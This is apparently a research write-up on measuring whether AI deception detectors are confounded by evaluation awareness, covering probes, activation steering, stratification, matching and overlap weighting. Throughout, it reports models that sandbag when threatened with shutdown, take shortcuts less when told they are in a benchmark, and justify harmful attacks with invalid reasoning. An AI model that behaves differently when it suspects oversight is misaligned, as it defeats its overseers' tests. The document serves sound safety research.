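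The direction also depends on the prompts used to find it. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of announcing real use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside each. He compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Across ten small open models, the cosine was 0.9995 between directions found with the same pair of announcements but different tasks, and 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees) between directions found with different pairs.

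In four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the announcement of real use reversed the correlation between model size and measured awareness, from +0.94 to −0.82. The 77.8% therefore reflects one set of questions as well as Llama's activations. Repeating the overlap analysis with directions from several announcements would show how much of the 77.8% depends on the choice of announcement.

### Asking, reading and probing

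Researchers can also measure awareness by asking the model or by reading what it writes. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. For the questions, they either showed models two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation, or loaded one transcript and asked about it afterwards. Asking measures what a model can work out when someone raises the subject.

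Reading a model's output measures how often it mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so its zero means little. Reading the output may also become less useful, because UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

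Probe scores for evaluation awareness correlate weakly with the awareness models express in writing. Heidari and colleagues had a language model rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness, and compared this rating with their probe's score for the prompt. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in all six models.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. The judge gave a zero to at least 93.9% of responses in every model. If a share p of responses is above zero and the rest are tied, the rank correlation can't exceed roughly

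√(3p(1 − p))

For the model that mentioned tests most often, p was 6.1%, so even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.41. For the model that mentioned them least, p was 0.17% and the limit was 0.07. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than the best one from random directions.

A model's answers to direct questions can also contradict its written reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.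 A model's written remark about being tested may therefore be an excuse for its behaviour rather than the cause.

Other disagreements come from how awareness is defined. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the awareness score, from 1 to 10, that Anthropic uses in audits of its models. An investigator examines the model's internal states, and a judge gives 6 or more only if the awareness seems connected to a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more. A probe would also count awareness that made no difference to the model's choices. As cheema points out, even the stricter score doesn't measure the direction or size of the effect of awareness on the model's behaviour.

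### Awareness from the task and from the environment

Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of evaluation awareness. It can be task-driven, arising from the request itself (such as an unusually high-stakes job), or environment-driven, arising from the surroundings (such as tool outputs that look fake).

To separate them, the researchers summarised tasks from records of their own institute's use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and had models do the same tasks in a simulated environment. When the models compared these simulated transcripts with the real ones, most did no better than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. Scenarios with an opportunity to sabotage research were still easy to recognise in the same environment, and the models often cited the high stakes in their reasoning.

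Souly and colleagues argue that a model's awareness of being tested need not invalidate an evaluation when the task itself prompts it. The model would also suspect a test if it met the same high-stakes tasks in real use, so its behaviour should carry over. But a deception detector that responds to this awareness would still raise false alarms on honest high-stakes work, which is probably where developers most want to use it.

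The environment is also the easier of the two sources to vary, because a researcher can change it without changing the task. Making the task less suspicious usually means lowering the stakes or removing the opportunity to deceive, which changes what the test measures.

### Why do awareness and deception go together?

Sometimes evaluation awareness and deception are linked only by the way researchers assembled the data. If the deceptive responses come from the insider-trading scenario and the honest ones from Alpaca, awareness will accompany deception even if it has no effect on whether the model lies. Adjusting for awareness is right in this case, because anything the detector gains from it would disappear if the scenarios and the ordinary chats were equally realistic.

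Awareness can also cause deception, as in sandbagging. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama that it was taking a test of dangerous knowledge, that it would face shutdown if it did too well, and that it should answer wrongly. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a note that the model was really in deployment and shouldn't worry about being shut down recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. Because the note addressed both the test and the threat, removing the threat may have mattered more than changing the model's belief about the test.

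When evaluation awareness causes a model to deceive, adjusting for awareness can remove part of what a detector should pick up. This happens if the aim is to detect the whole process in which a model recognises a test and hides its ability for that reason. Comparing sandbagging with honest effort at the same level of awareness still shows whether the detector responds to anything beyond awareness.

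Evaluation awareness can also reduce bad behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. This is a quick, tentative result from one environment. If it holds more widely, such a model would tend to give deceptive responses when the setting seemed less like a test, and a detector of awareness would score those responses lower than honest ones.

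A model's belief about the purpose of a test may affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also named an objective. A probe that only distinguishes tests from real use may therefore miss the part of evaluation awareness that affects behaviour.

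Finally, selecting transcripts on both awareness and deception can produce the link. In Souly and colleagues' evaluations, another model plays the user and the environment, and it can rewind the conversation and try again. It often rewinds when the tested model refuses or shows awareness, so the final branches are a selected sample.

Suppose a similar evaluator is looking for deception. It starts with 100 branches of each combination of aware or unaware and honest or deceptive, so the two properties are unrelated. It then discards 80% of the branches that are aware, honest or both. These invented numbers leave:

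| | Honest | Deceptive | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Unaware | 20 | 100 | 83% |

The selection alone now makes deception correlate with a lack of awareness, so a detector that responded only to awareness would have an AUROC of 0.33. Comparing honest and deceptive branches within each row solves the problem, but only if the researcher's measure of awareness matches what the evaluator reacted to. The evaluator reacts to written remarks, which a probe may not track. Keeping the discarded branches is safer, and Souly and colleagues report results for all branches as well as for the last one.

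### Rewriting prompts to look real

A researcher who can change evaluation awareness directly doesn't have to rely on patterns already in the data. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* with 371 of Apollo Research's role-play scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each prompt, intended to be more natural. The researchers kept the version that Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored as most like real use, or the original if no version scored higher.

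Rewriting the prompts and keeping the best of seven versions raised the share above the probe's threshold for real use from 14.8% to 26.4%, so the probe still classified nearly three quarters as tests. Random changes to the sentences gave a share of 15.1%, but that control is too weak because it did not include the same best-of-seven selection. Some of the gain could come from selecting rewrites that happened to exploit the probe's errors.

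Across six models, deceptive responses fell by an average of about 25 percentage points after rewriting. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to evaluation awareness, but their published examples suggest another explanation, which is that the rewriting changed the task as well as the realism. In one original, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline, and the manager asks why. In the rewrite, a user has missed the deadline and asks the model what to tell the manager. The model is now giving advice instead of speaking as someone with a reason to lie, and it is easier to advise honesty than to confess.

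Xiong and colleagues measured behaviour, but the same method can test a detector if the rewrites are stricter. Each rewrite should keep the model's role, the fact it might hide, its reason for hiding it and the question. The researcher should check the change in awareness with a measure that played no part in choosing the rewrites, such as Souly and colleagues' comparison of two transcripts. The next step is to insert the same honest reply and the same deceptive reply after both versions of the prompt, so that a change in the model's behaviour cannot affect the labels. The detector then scores all four combinations. An invented result might be:

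| | Honest reply | Deceptive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Realistic prompt | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Deception shifts this detector's score by 1.0 under either prompt, and the change in realism shifts it by 1.2. If the bottom-right score were 0.9 instead, the detector would respond to deception almost only in staged scenarios.

### Steering the activations

The other approach leaves the prompt alone and changes the activations while the model runs. Hua and colleagues used it to make a model behave during a test as it did with real users. They derived their steering direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair says that the model is talking to a real user, and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Heidari and colleagues reused these pairs. Steering towards the evaluator side raised the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on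 the 0-to-3 scale, depending on the model. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested, even though it barely predicts those statements.

To test a deception detector, a researcher could steer honest responses towards "test" and see whether their scores rise. There is a trap, however. Let v be an awareness direction of length 1 that points towards "test", and let α be the strength of the steering. The steered activation is

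h′ = h + αv

and a linear deception probe with weights w gives it the score

w · h′ = w · h + α(w · v)

where w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ. If w also has length 1, this dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Unless they are at right angles, the score changes by α(w · v) as a matter of arithmetic, even if the model makes no use of the added vector.

With an α of 20 and a cosine of 0.1, every score rises by 2. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. Steering then raises the false positive rate from 1% to 37%. The AUROC stays the same if the researcher steers the honest and deceptive responses equally, since all the scores move together.

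Steering at an earlier layer than the one the probe reads gives the model a chance to respond. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the added vector is carried forward along with any changes it causes. If Δ is the sum of those changes, the score moves by

α(w · v) + w · Δ

Only the second term reflects the model's own processing. The researcher can calculate the first term and subtract it.

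Ordinary random directions are a poor baseline here. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.01, so a random vector of the same strength would move the score by only about 0.2. An awareness direction with a cosine of 0.1 with w would move the score much more, even if the model's later layers did not respond to it. A fairer baseline uses random directions that have the same dot product with w as v. Adding them directly changes the score by the same amount as adding v, so any remaining difference must come from the later layers.

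### Removing a direction

A researcher might instead try to delete awareness and see whether the detector still works. Removing the component of an activation along v gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v

and the deception score becomes

w · h − (h · v)(w · v)

The arithmetic effect is now larger for activations further along v, so it can change the AUROC as well as the false positive rate.

Even if the scores barely change, the model may still represent that it is being tested. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with an activation that stores the same value twice, as (y, y). A probe might read only the first number. Removing the direction it reads leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number.

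Jiang found the same thing in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing a probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the altered activations, and in 58 of 60 cases its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. Awareness probes may behave differently, but Noël's results give a reason to expect the same problem. When two awareness directions have a cosine of 0.37, removing one takes away only 14% (0.37²) of the other's squared length.

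A stronger method removes one direction, trains a new probe, removes that probe's direction, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. In two larger pretrained models, removing all these directions eliminated 71% and 89% of the accuracy on the task, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 3%. Information that only a nonlinear probe could read may remain. Removing many awareness directions could also delete part of the deception signal if the two overlap, so a drop in the detector's AUROC would not prove that the detector had relied on awareness.

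### Does awareness drive sandbagging?

Two attempts to reduce sandbagging by steering have had little success. Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with their probe's direction and recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. They also steered with individual features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separately labelled components. Features related to deception and testing recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. Some of the recovery may therefore come from disrupting the instruction to fail rather than from changing how the model represents the test.

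In June 2026, an independent researcher ran a small preliminary study on Llama 3.1 8B prompted to sandbag. The researcher built an awareness direction from prompts that varied the test cue separately from the format. At layer 24, the direction separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.99 when the wording was familiar, but only 0.635 when it was new, about the same as simple baselines. At layers 8 to 14, the AUROC on new wording was 0.865 to 0.910.

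The researcher had decided in advance to run the main steering test at whichever candidate layer generalised best, which was layer 12. Moving from the strongest steering in one direction to the strongest in the other changed accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, short of the 5 points set beforehand as a meaningful effect. A comparison with 24 random directions gave a p-value of 0.20. At layer 24 the change was 11.3 points, but accuracy moved the wrong way and the change was no larger than random directions produced.

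The steering may have been too weak. Even the strongest setting barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts, and the researcher planned to repeat the test with stronger steering. The test was also limited because the prompt instructed the model to sandbag. A model following that instruction doesn't need to recognise a test, so the result provides little evidence about a model that decides to sandbag after recognising one.

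The direction also failed to predict which of 153 questions the model had sandbagged (AUROC 0.54). A question was labeled as sandbagged if the model answered it correctly under an honest prompt and wrongly under the sandbagging prompt. A second method, which adds noise to the model's weights to see whether hidden ability reappears, matched those labels on only 54% of the questions. The low AUROC could therefore be due to unreliable labels as much as to a failure of the awareness direction.

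## How do stratification and matching separate deception from a nuisance?

Rewriting prompts and steering activations both require running the model again, and neither reliably changes only evaluation awareness. A researcher can instead control for a nuisance by choosing which transcripts to compare. In stratification, the researcher sorts transcripts into groups with the same level of the nuisance and compares deceptive with honest ones only within each group. In matching, the researcher chooses or writes transcripts so that the deceptive and honest sets have the same mix of nuisance levels.

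### AUROC within groups

Suppose that group g contains n_g deceptive transcripts and m_g honest ones, which makes n_g × m_g possible pairs. The within-group AUROC, A_g, is the share of those pairs in which the deceptive transcript scores higher, with ties counting as half. To combine the groups, weight each by its number of pairs:

A_within = Σ (n_g × m_g × A_g) / Σ (n_g × m_g)

The stratified AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive transcript scores above a random honest one from the same group. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* (White and Rapsomaniki, 2014) defines the same kind of measure for medical risk scores, using only pairs of patients who match on a characteristic such as age.

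Take an invented test set of 500 deceptive and 500 honest transcripts. Of the deceptive ones, 400 are test-like and 100 ordinary. Of the honest ones, 100 are test-like and 400 ordinary. A probe fires on 90% of test-like transcripts and 10% of ordinary ones, whether or not they are deceptive. It therefore catches 360 + 10 of the 500 deceptive transcripts, or 74%, and flags 90 + 40 of the 500 honest ones, or 26%. For a detector that only fires or stays quiet,

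AUROC = (1 + catch rate − false positive rate) / 2

which gives 0.74 here. Inside the test-like group the catch rate and the false positive rate are both 90%, and inside the ordinary group both are 10%, so the AUROC is 0.5 in each. Splitting up the 250,000 pairs shows where the 0.74 comes from.

| Deceptive transcript | Honest transcript | Share of pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like | Test-like | 16% | 0.5 |
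| Ordinary | Ordinary | 16% | 0.5 |
| Test-like | Ordinary | 64% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | Test-like | 4% | 0.1 |

Only about a third of the pairs match a lie with an honest transcript of the same kind, either both test-like or both ordinary. The probe's apparent skill comes entirely from pairs that match a test-like lie with an ordinary honest transcript.

The makeup of a test set can therefore raise or lower a detector's score. White and Rapsomaniki found this in data on 349,137 people from 82 studies of heart disease and stroke. A risk score that included age seemed to predict better in studies with a wider range of ages, but that pattern disappeared when they compared only people of similar age. By the same logic, a deception detector may score higher on a benchmark that mixes blatant tests with ordinary chat than on one where every scenario is equally staged.

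A nuisance can also make a good detector look worse. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) show in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* that this happens even when the share of positive cases is the same in every group. Suppose deception and test-likeness each add 2 points to a detector's score, and the scores are otherwise normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the deceptive transcripts and half of the honest ones are test-like. The AUROC is 0.92 among the test-like transcripts and 0.92 among the rest, but only 0.84 overall, because deceptive transcripts that are not test-like get the same average score as honest ones that are.

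That detector would still be hard to use, because a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary honest transcripts would flag 37% of test-like honest ones. The within-group AUROC doesn't show this, since it never compares scores between groups. As Janes and colleagues explain, an adjusted curve describes a test with a separate threshold for each group, and a monitor can apply separate thresholds only if it knows which group a transcript belongs to. Researchers therefore still need to measure the false positive rate on honest test-like text, which is the negative control exposure.

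The choice of weights matters when groups are lopsided. Suppose one group has 95 deceptive transcripts, 5 honest ones and an AUROC of 0.6, and another has 50 of each and an AUROC of 0.9. Weighting by pairs gives a combined AUROC of 0.85. Weighting by the number of deceptive transcripts, as Janes and colleagues do, gives 0.70. The lower figure better reflects how the detector does on a typical lie, but it depends heavily on five honest transcripts. Reporting each group's result as well is safer, since a detector may work in one group and fail in the other.

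AUROC estimates from small groups are also noisy. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confidence relates to deception in language models, reports an AUROC only when both classes contain at least ten responses. That minimum is low, because with ten responses in each class, a detector that scores at random would have an AUROC between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of samples.

### What if the measure of awareness is noisy?

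In the example, the researcher knew which transcripts were test-like. Suppose instead that the researcher uses a measure that is right 80% of the time for both deceptive and honest transcripts. The group labeled test-like then contains 340 deceptive transcripts, 320 of them correctly labeled, and 160 honest ones, 80 of them correctly labeled. The probe fires on 85% of the 340 deceptive transcripts and 50% of the 160 honest ones, for an AUROC of 0.68. The AUROC is the same in the group labeled ordinary.

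So a probe that does not track deception appears to detect it in both groups. The measure makes mistakes at the same rate for both kinds of transcript, but the effects are unequal because most honest transcripts are ordinary. Even a modest error rate puts many of them in the wrong group, where they lower the honest average.

| Accuracy of the measure | AUROC in each measured group | Share of the bias that remains |
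|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.74 | 100% |
| 74% | 0.70 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 74% |
| 90% | 0.61 | 47% |
| 95% | 0.56 | 27% |
| 99% | 0.51 | 6% |

Adjusting for a noisy measure of awareness leaves most of the bias, and current measures are noisy. Nguyen and colleagues' awareness probe has an AUROC of 0.816. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, the best threshold classifies about 74% of prompts correctly, and stratifying by that threshold would remove only about a sixth of the bias in this example. Dividing the scores into many narrow bands wouldn't help, because the pooled AUROC would be about 0.71.

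Even 74% may be optimistic for sorting individual prompts. Heidari and colleagues point out that an AUROC between a set of tests and a set of real requests measures how well a probe separates the two sets, and a probe can do that well but still rank prompts poorly within one set. Their probe separated the sets, but its score carried less than 0.04 nats of information about how much awareness a given response expressed, compared with 0.69 nats for a fair coin toss. The figure is low partly because the models rarely mentioned tests. Still, stratification requires ranking individual prompts, and nobody has shown that these probes can do that.

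A researcher who knows the error rate can undo its effect. In the example, the measure calls 68% of the deceptive transcripts test-like. If the true share is p and the measure is 80% accurate, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.68, so p is 0.8. This also gives the true makeup of each measured group: 94% of the deceptive transcripts in the measured test-like group are really test-like, and 50% of those in the measured ordinary group. Let x be the share of truly test-like lies on which the probe fires, and y the share of truly ordinary ones. The probe fires on 85% of the lies in the measured test-like group and 50% of those in the other, so

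0.94x + 0.06y = 0.85

0.50x + 0.50y = 0.50

For the deceptive transcripts, the rates x and y are about 0.9 and 0.1. The honest transcripts have the same two rates, so the probe does not respond to deception.

The correction works only if the measure's errors are unrelated to the detector's. That is doubtful when both are probes on the same model's activations, because an odd phrase could cause errors in both. The correction also requires the measure's true accuracy on the deception data, which is hard to establish because researchers have no certain record of what the model believed about its situation.

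### Exact pairs

A researcher can control for the nuisance without measuring it by giving each prompt two replies, one honest and one deceptive. The activations at the end of the prompt are then identical, because they don't depend on the reply. Any suspicion the prompt raises is therefore the same for both replies, even if no probe can detect it. The shared-persona prefill of von Klinski and colleagues is a comparison of this kind. In the formula for pooled AUROC, each prompt becomes a group with one deceptive and one honest reply, and the result is the share of prompts for which the deceptive reply scores higher.

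*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of true and deceptive replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same user question, and the system prompt contains sensitive and harmless facts that determine which reply is true. Because the two replies share a scenario, a detector can't tell them apart from the scenario alone.

Exact pairs do not remove differences between the replies themselves. If lies tend to be longer or vaguer than true answers, a detector can still use that. The suspicion raised by the prompt starts out equal within each pair but may diverge as the model processes its own reply.

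Some prompts never yield a pair of truthful and deceptive replies. In *Scaling Trends*, models wrote their own replies of both kinds, and about 90% of the DolusChat prompts produced a pair that passed a check by another model. Medical studies that match patients have the same problem. *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies of Therapeutics* (Hurwitz, Rathnayaka and colleagues, 2024) notes that matching discards patients without a partner, so the result applies to the patients who remain. If a model always lies in response to a prompt, it never writes an honest reply to match with the lie, and developers may care most about such prompts. Researchers can insert an honest reply, but then they are comparing text the model wrote with text it didn't.

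Paired data also need a paired test. *Confidently Deceptive* uses the exact McNemar test to compare deception rates between two conditions on the same items, and the test also suits detector verdicts. Suppose a detector checks 100 pairs of deceptive and honest replies. It flags both replies in 60 pairs, neither in 20, only the deceptive reply in 15 and only the honest one in 5. The 80 pairs with equal verdicts don't show which kind of reply the detector flags more often. If it were equally likely to flag either kind alone, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 in the other 20 pairs would have a probability of 0.04.

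### Matching distributions

Many datasets have no natural pairs, because the deceptive and honest transcripts come from different tasks. A researcher can still choose transcripts so that the two sets have the same overall distribution of a nuisance. To match length, for example, the researcher can group transcripts into bins by length and draw the same number of deceptive and honest ones from each bin. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for the number of messages as well as length, and capped each family of data at 8,000 transcripts so that no single setting would dominate.

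Matching features one at a time can leave their combinations unbalanced. Suppose a test set has 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts. Half of the deceptive ones are long and staged, and the rest are short and ordinary. Half of the honest ones are short and staged, and the rest are long and ordinary. Each feature looks balanced, because half of each group is long and half is staged. But a detector that fires on long, staged transcripts would still flag half the deceptive transcripts with no false positives, for an AUROC of 0.75.

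Hurwitz and colleagues recommend checking balance with the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They treat a value above 0.1 as a sign that the adjustment needs work. In the invented test set, 80% of deceptive transcripts and 20% of honest ones are test-like, so the standardised mean difference is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

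This check can mislead when the nuisance is hard to measure. If the researcher draws equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts from each group formed by the 80%-accurate measure, the standardised difference in measured test-likeness is zero. But 72% of the selected deceptive transcripts and 28% of the honest ones are actually test-like, a standardised difference of 0.98, so matching has corrected only about a third of the imbalance. Length is much easier to match because a computer can count characters without error.

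### Crossing the factors

Crossing means including every combination of the factors in equal numbers. Crossing deception with test-likeness gives four sets: test-like lies, ordinary lies, test-like honest replies and ordinary honest replies. Neither factor then predicts the other, and a researcher can see whether the detector responds differently to deception in test-like and ordinary settings. Each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of sets, so five factors need 32.

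Viliana Devbunova, in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed two factors to test probes for evaluation awareness. The target property is whether a prompt is a test, not whether the model is deceptive, and the suspected nuisance is the prompt's format. These probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from real chats. Benchmark questions have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so a probe might learn only the layout.

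Devbunova built four sets of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The tests in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The real requests in casual format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The real requests in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The tests in casual format were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue.

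The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the ShareGPT messages, so a probe could have told them apart by length. Devbunova divided the lengths of the benchmark questions into 30 bins and drew as many ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions from each bin, which gave two sets of 1,076 with similar lengths.

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark-format tests and casual real requests. The crossed probe was trained on all four sets, and Devbunova tested it on the 20% of the data held out from training. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

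| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | Three benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe looks almost perfect on the two sets it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.99 calculated from these verdicts. When prompts are compared only within the same format, its AUROC falls to 0.52 for benchmark format and 0.50 for casual format, while the crossed probe gets 0.96 and 1.00. The results hardly changed at the other layers tested, where the standard probe still classified about 94% of the reformatted real requests as tests.

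Two further checks support the conclusion that the standard probe responds to layout. When real requests were rewritten in an academic tone with their layout unchanged, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. DeepSeek-V3 had also filled in answers in some of the multiple-choice rewrites. After Devbunova removed these answers, the share of rewrites that the probe classified as tests rose from 55–70% to 94–95%. The answers had been masking part of the effect of layout, so anyone who uses a model to rewrite prompts should read a sample of the output.

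### Did the crossed probe learn which dataset a prompt came from?

The evidence that the crossed probe recognises tests is much weaker. Devbunova crossed purpose with format but not with source. Every real request in the experiment comes from ShareGPT, and no test does. People ask chatbots for code, emails and essays, and those topics remain when the requests are rewritten as multiple choice. A probe that recognised ShareGPT topics would produce the same results, and testing on a held-out fifth of the same data can't rule this out.

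The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more plausible. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue and calls the result an approximation of a conversational test. A single opening line contains few signs of a test, so a probe that identifies every one has probably learned the style of MuTual dialogues. The probe may also be using length, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the two sets used to train the standard probe, and the MuTual lines are shorter than the rest.

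Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. A probe that had learned to recognize its training sources would miss tests from unfamiliar ones. However, a harmful request can look like something a real user might send, so the model itself may not have represented these prompts as tests. The experiment also covers only linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model.

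Testing the crossed probe on new sources would help settle the question. The probe should flag tests from a benchmark it wasn't trained on, but not real requests from a different collection of chats. A negative control would compare the probe's scores on ShareGPT and that other collection. Neither contains tests, so a sound probe should give both similar scores.

Noël's design avoids the problem by placing every task inside both an announcement of a test and one of real use, so the task's source can't reveal whether a prompt is labeled as a test or as real use. The wording of the announcements could still reveal it, so he calls for many announcements, with every test announcement paired with every real-use one, and for a score for each prompt as well as the average.

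### Overlap, and what to do when it fails

All these methods need both deceptive and honest transcripts at each level of the nuisance, a condition epidemiologists call positivity or overlap. If the test-like group contains no honest transcripts, m_g is zero and the group contributes no pairs to the pooled AUROC. The result may look sound, but it describes only the ordinary transcripts.

This becomes a practical problem when a model almost always suspects a test. In one of UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. At that rate, 1,000 transcripts would include about 40 in which the model had no such thought. If it deceived in a tenth of cases whether or not it suspected a test, about 4 of those 40 would be deceptive, and a researcher would need about 2,500 transcripts to get ten deceptive ones in which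 it suspected nothing.

The size of the unaware group depends on the measure. In Anthropic's own audits, cheema reports, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the score at which awareness appears to shape a concrete choice. Treating the other 57% as unaware would create the measurement problem described above, because that group includes scores from 2 to 5, which cover transcripts where the evidence of awareness is weak or where awareness is present but doesn't affect anything. Dividing aware transcripts by how strongly the model suspects a test might be more useful, if researchers had a measure good enough to do so.

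Overlap can also be thin when awareness makes a model behave better, because few of the aware runs are then bad. In the small experiment by peralice, adding one line about a benchmark to the prompt cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut from 34% to 7%. With 100 runs of each kind, there would be 34 × 66 = 2,244 pairs of a bad run and a good run without the line, and 7 × 93 = 651 with it. Runs without the line would carry over three quarters of the weight in a pooled AUROC, so a poor result on the seven bad runs with it could easily go unnoticed.

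Medical studies often correct for a nuisance with inverse probability weighting. Let e be the share of transcripts at a given nuisance level that are deceptive. The method multiplies each deceptive transcript by 1/e and each honest one by 1/(1 − e), so that both sets have about the same mix of nuisance levels as the whole collection. When almost all the transcripts at one level are of one kind, the few others get very large weights. In a group of 99 deceptive transcripts and 1 honest one, the honest one gets a weight of 100, and a single labelling mistake could decide the result.

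Hurwitz and colleagues describe overlap weighting as an answer to this problem. It gives each deceptive transcript the weight 1 − e and each honest one the weight e. In the invented test set, e is 0.8 for test-like transcripts and 0.2 for ordinary ones. The 400 test-like lies then have a total weight of 80, as do the 100 test-like honest transcripts, the 100 ordinary lies and the 400 ordinary honest transcripts. Test-likeness no longer predicts deception, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.5, as it should. In the group of 99 and 1, each side would have a total weight of 0.99, so the group would barely affect the result.

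Weighting cannot supply comparisons that are missing from the data. Overlap weighting gives more weight to situations where deception and honesty both occur, but the resulting average may not describe any situation a developer would recognise. Hurwitz and colleagues prefer to exclude a subgroup that can be plainly described, because readers then know whom the result covers. For a detector, a similarly clear limitation would be "tested only on scenarios that the model took for tests". It is better to obtain the missing transcripts, either by inserting honest and deceptive replies after the same prompts or by collecting honest examples from real high-stakes work.

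### When adjustment removes the signal

Matching on every available feature can leave hardly any pairs. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 transcripts would average less than one per combination. Some features also shouldn't be matched even with unlimited data. Matching on something that is not a confounder can reduce precision or introduce bias, which epidemiologists call overmatching.

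*COSMOS-E* (Dekkers, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2019), a guide to reviewing studies of the causes of disease, describes confounding as the result of a common cause of exposure and outcome. A staged prompt is such a cause if it makes a model more likely to lie and also raises the detector's score, but a consequence of lying is not.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 prompts in the invented test set are equally realistic, and that writing a lie makes the model suspect a test. Suspicion arises in 400 of the 500 deceptive transcripts and, for unrelated reasons, in 100 of the 500 honest ones. The probe fires on 90% of transcripts with suspicion and 10% of those without. Every number is the same as before, including the AUROC of 0.5 within each group. But the probe is now responding to an effect of deception, and stratifying by suspicion removes the signal it detects. The probe might still raise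 false alarms when something else makes a model suspicious, but its overall AUROC of 0.74 on these prompts is not an artefact of how the researcher assembled the data.

The researcher can't distinguish the two cases from the scores alone and needs to know whether the suspicion came before the lie. Hurwitz and colleagues build their adjustments from baseline characteristics, which are facts about patients from before treatment. For a detector, the baseline is everything before the reply, so researchers could match on the prompt and the activations at its last token. Matching on the reply's length, tone or vagueness is riskier, because lying may change them. For instance, matching on vagueness would keep the bluntest lies and the vaguest honest answers, and a detector that catches typical lies might do badly on both.

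Some nuisances help to predict deception, as when recognising a test leads a model to sandbag. Age similarly helps to predict heart disease, yet White and Rapsomaniki explain that stratifying by age lowers the measured accuracy of a risk score, especially one closely tied to age. For such cases, Janes and colleagues suggest asking how much a diagnostic test adds to what the other factor already provides. In the invented test set, labelling every test-like transcript deceptive gives an AUROC of 0.80, compared with the probe's 0.74. A developer who already knew which transcripts were test-like would therefore gain nothing from the probe, whether or not recognising a test causes deception.

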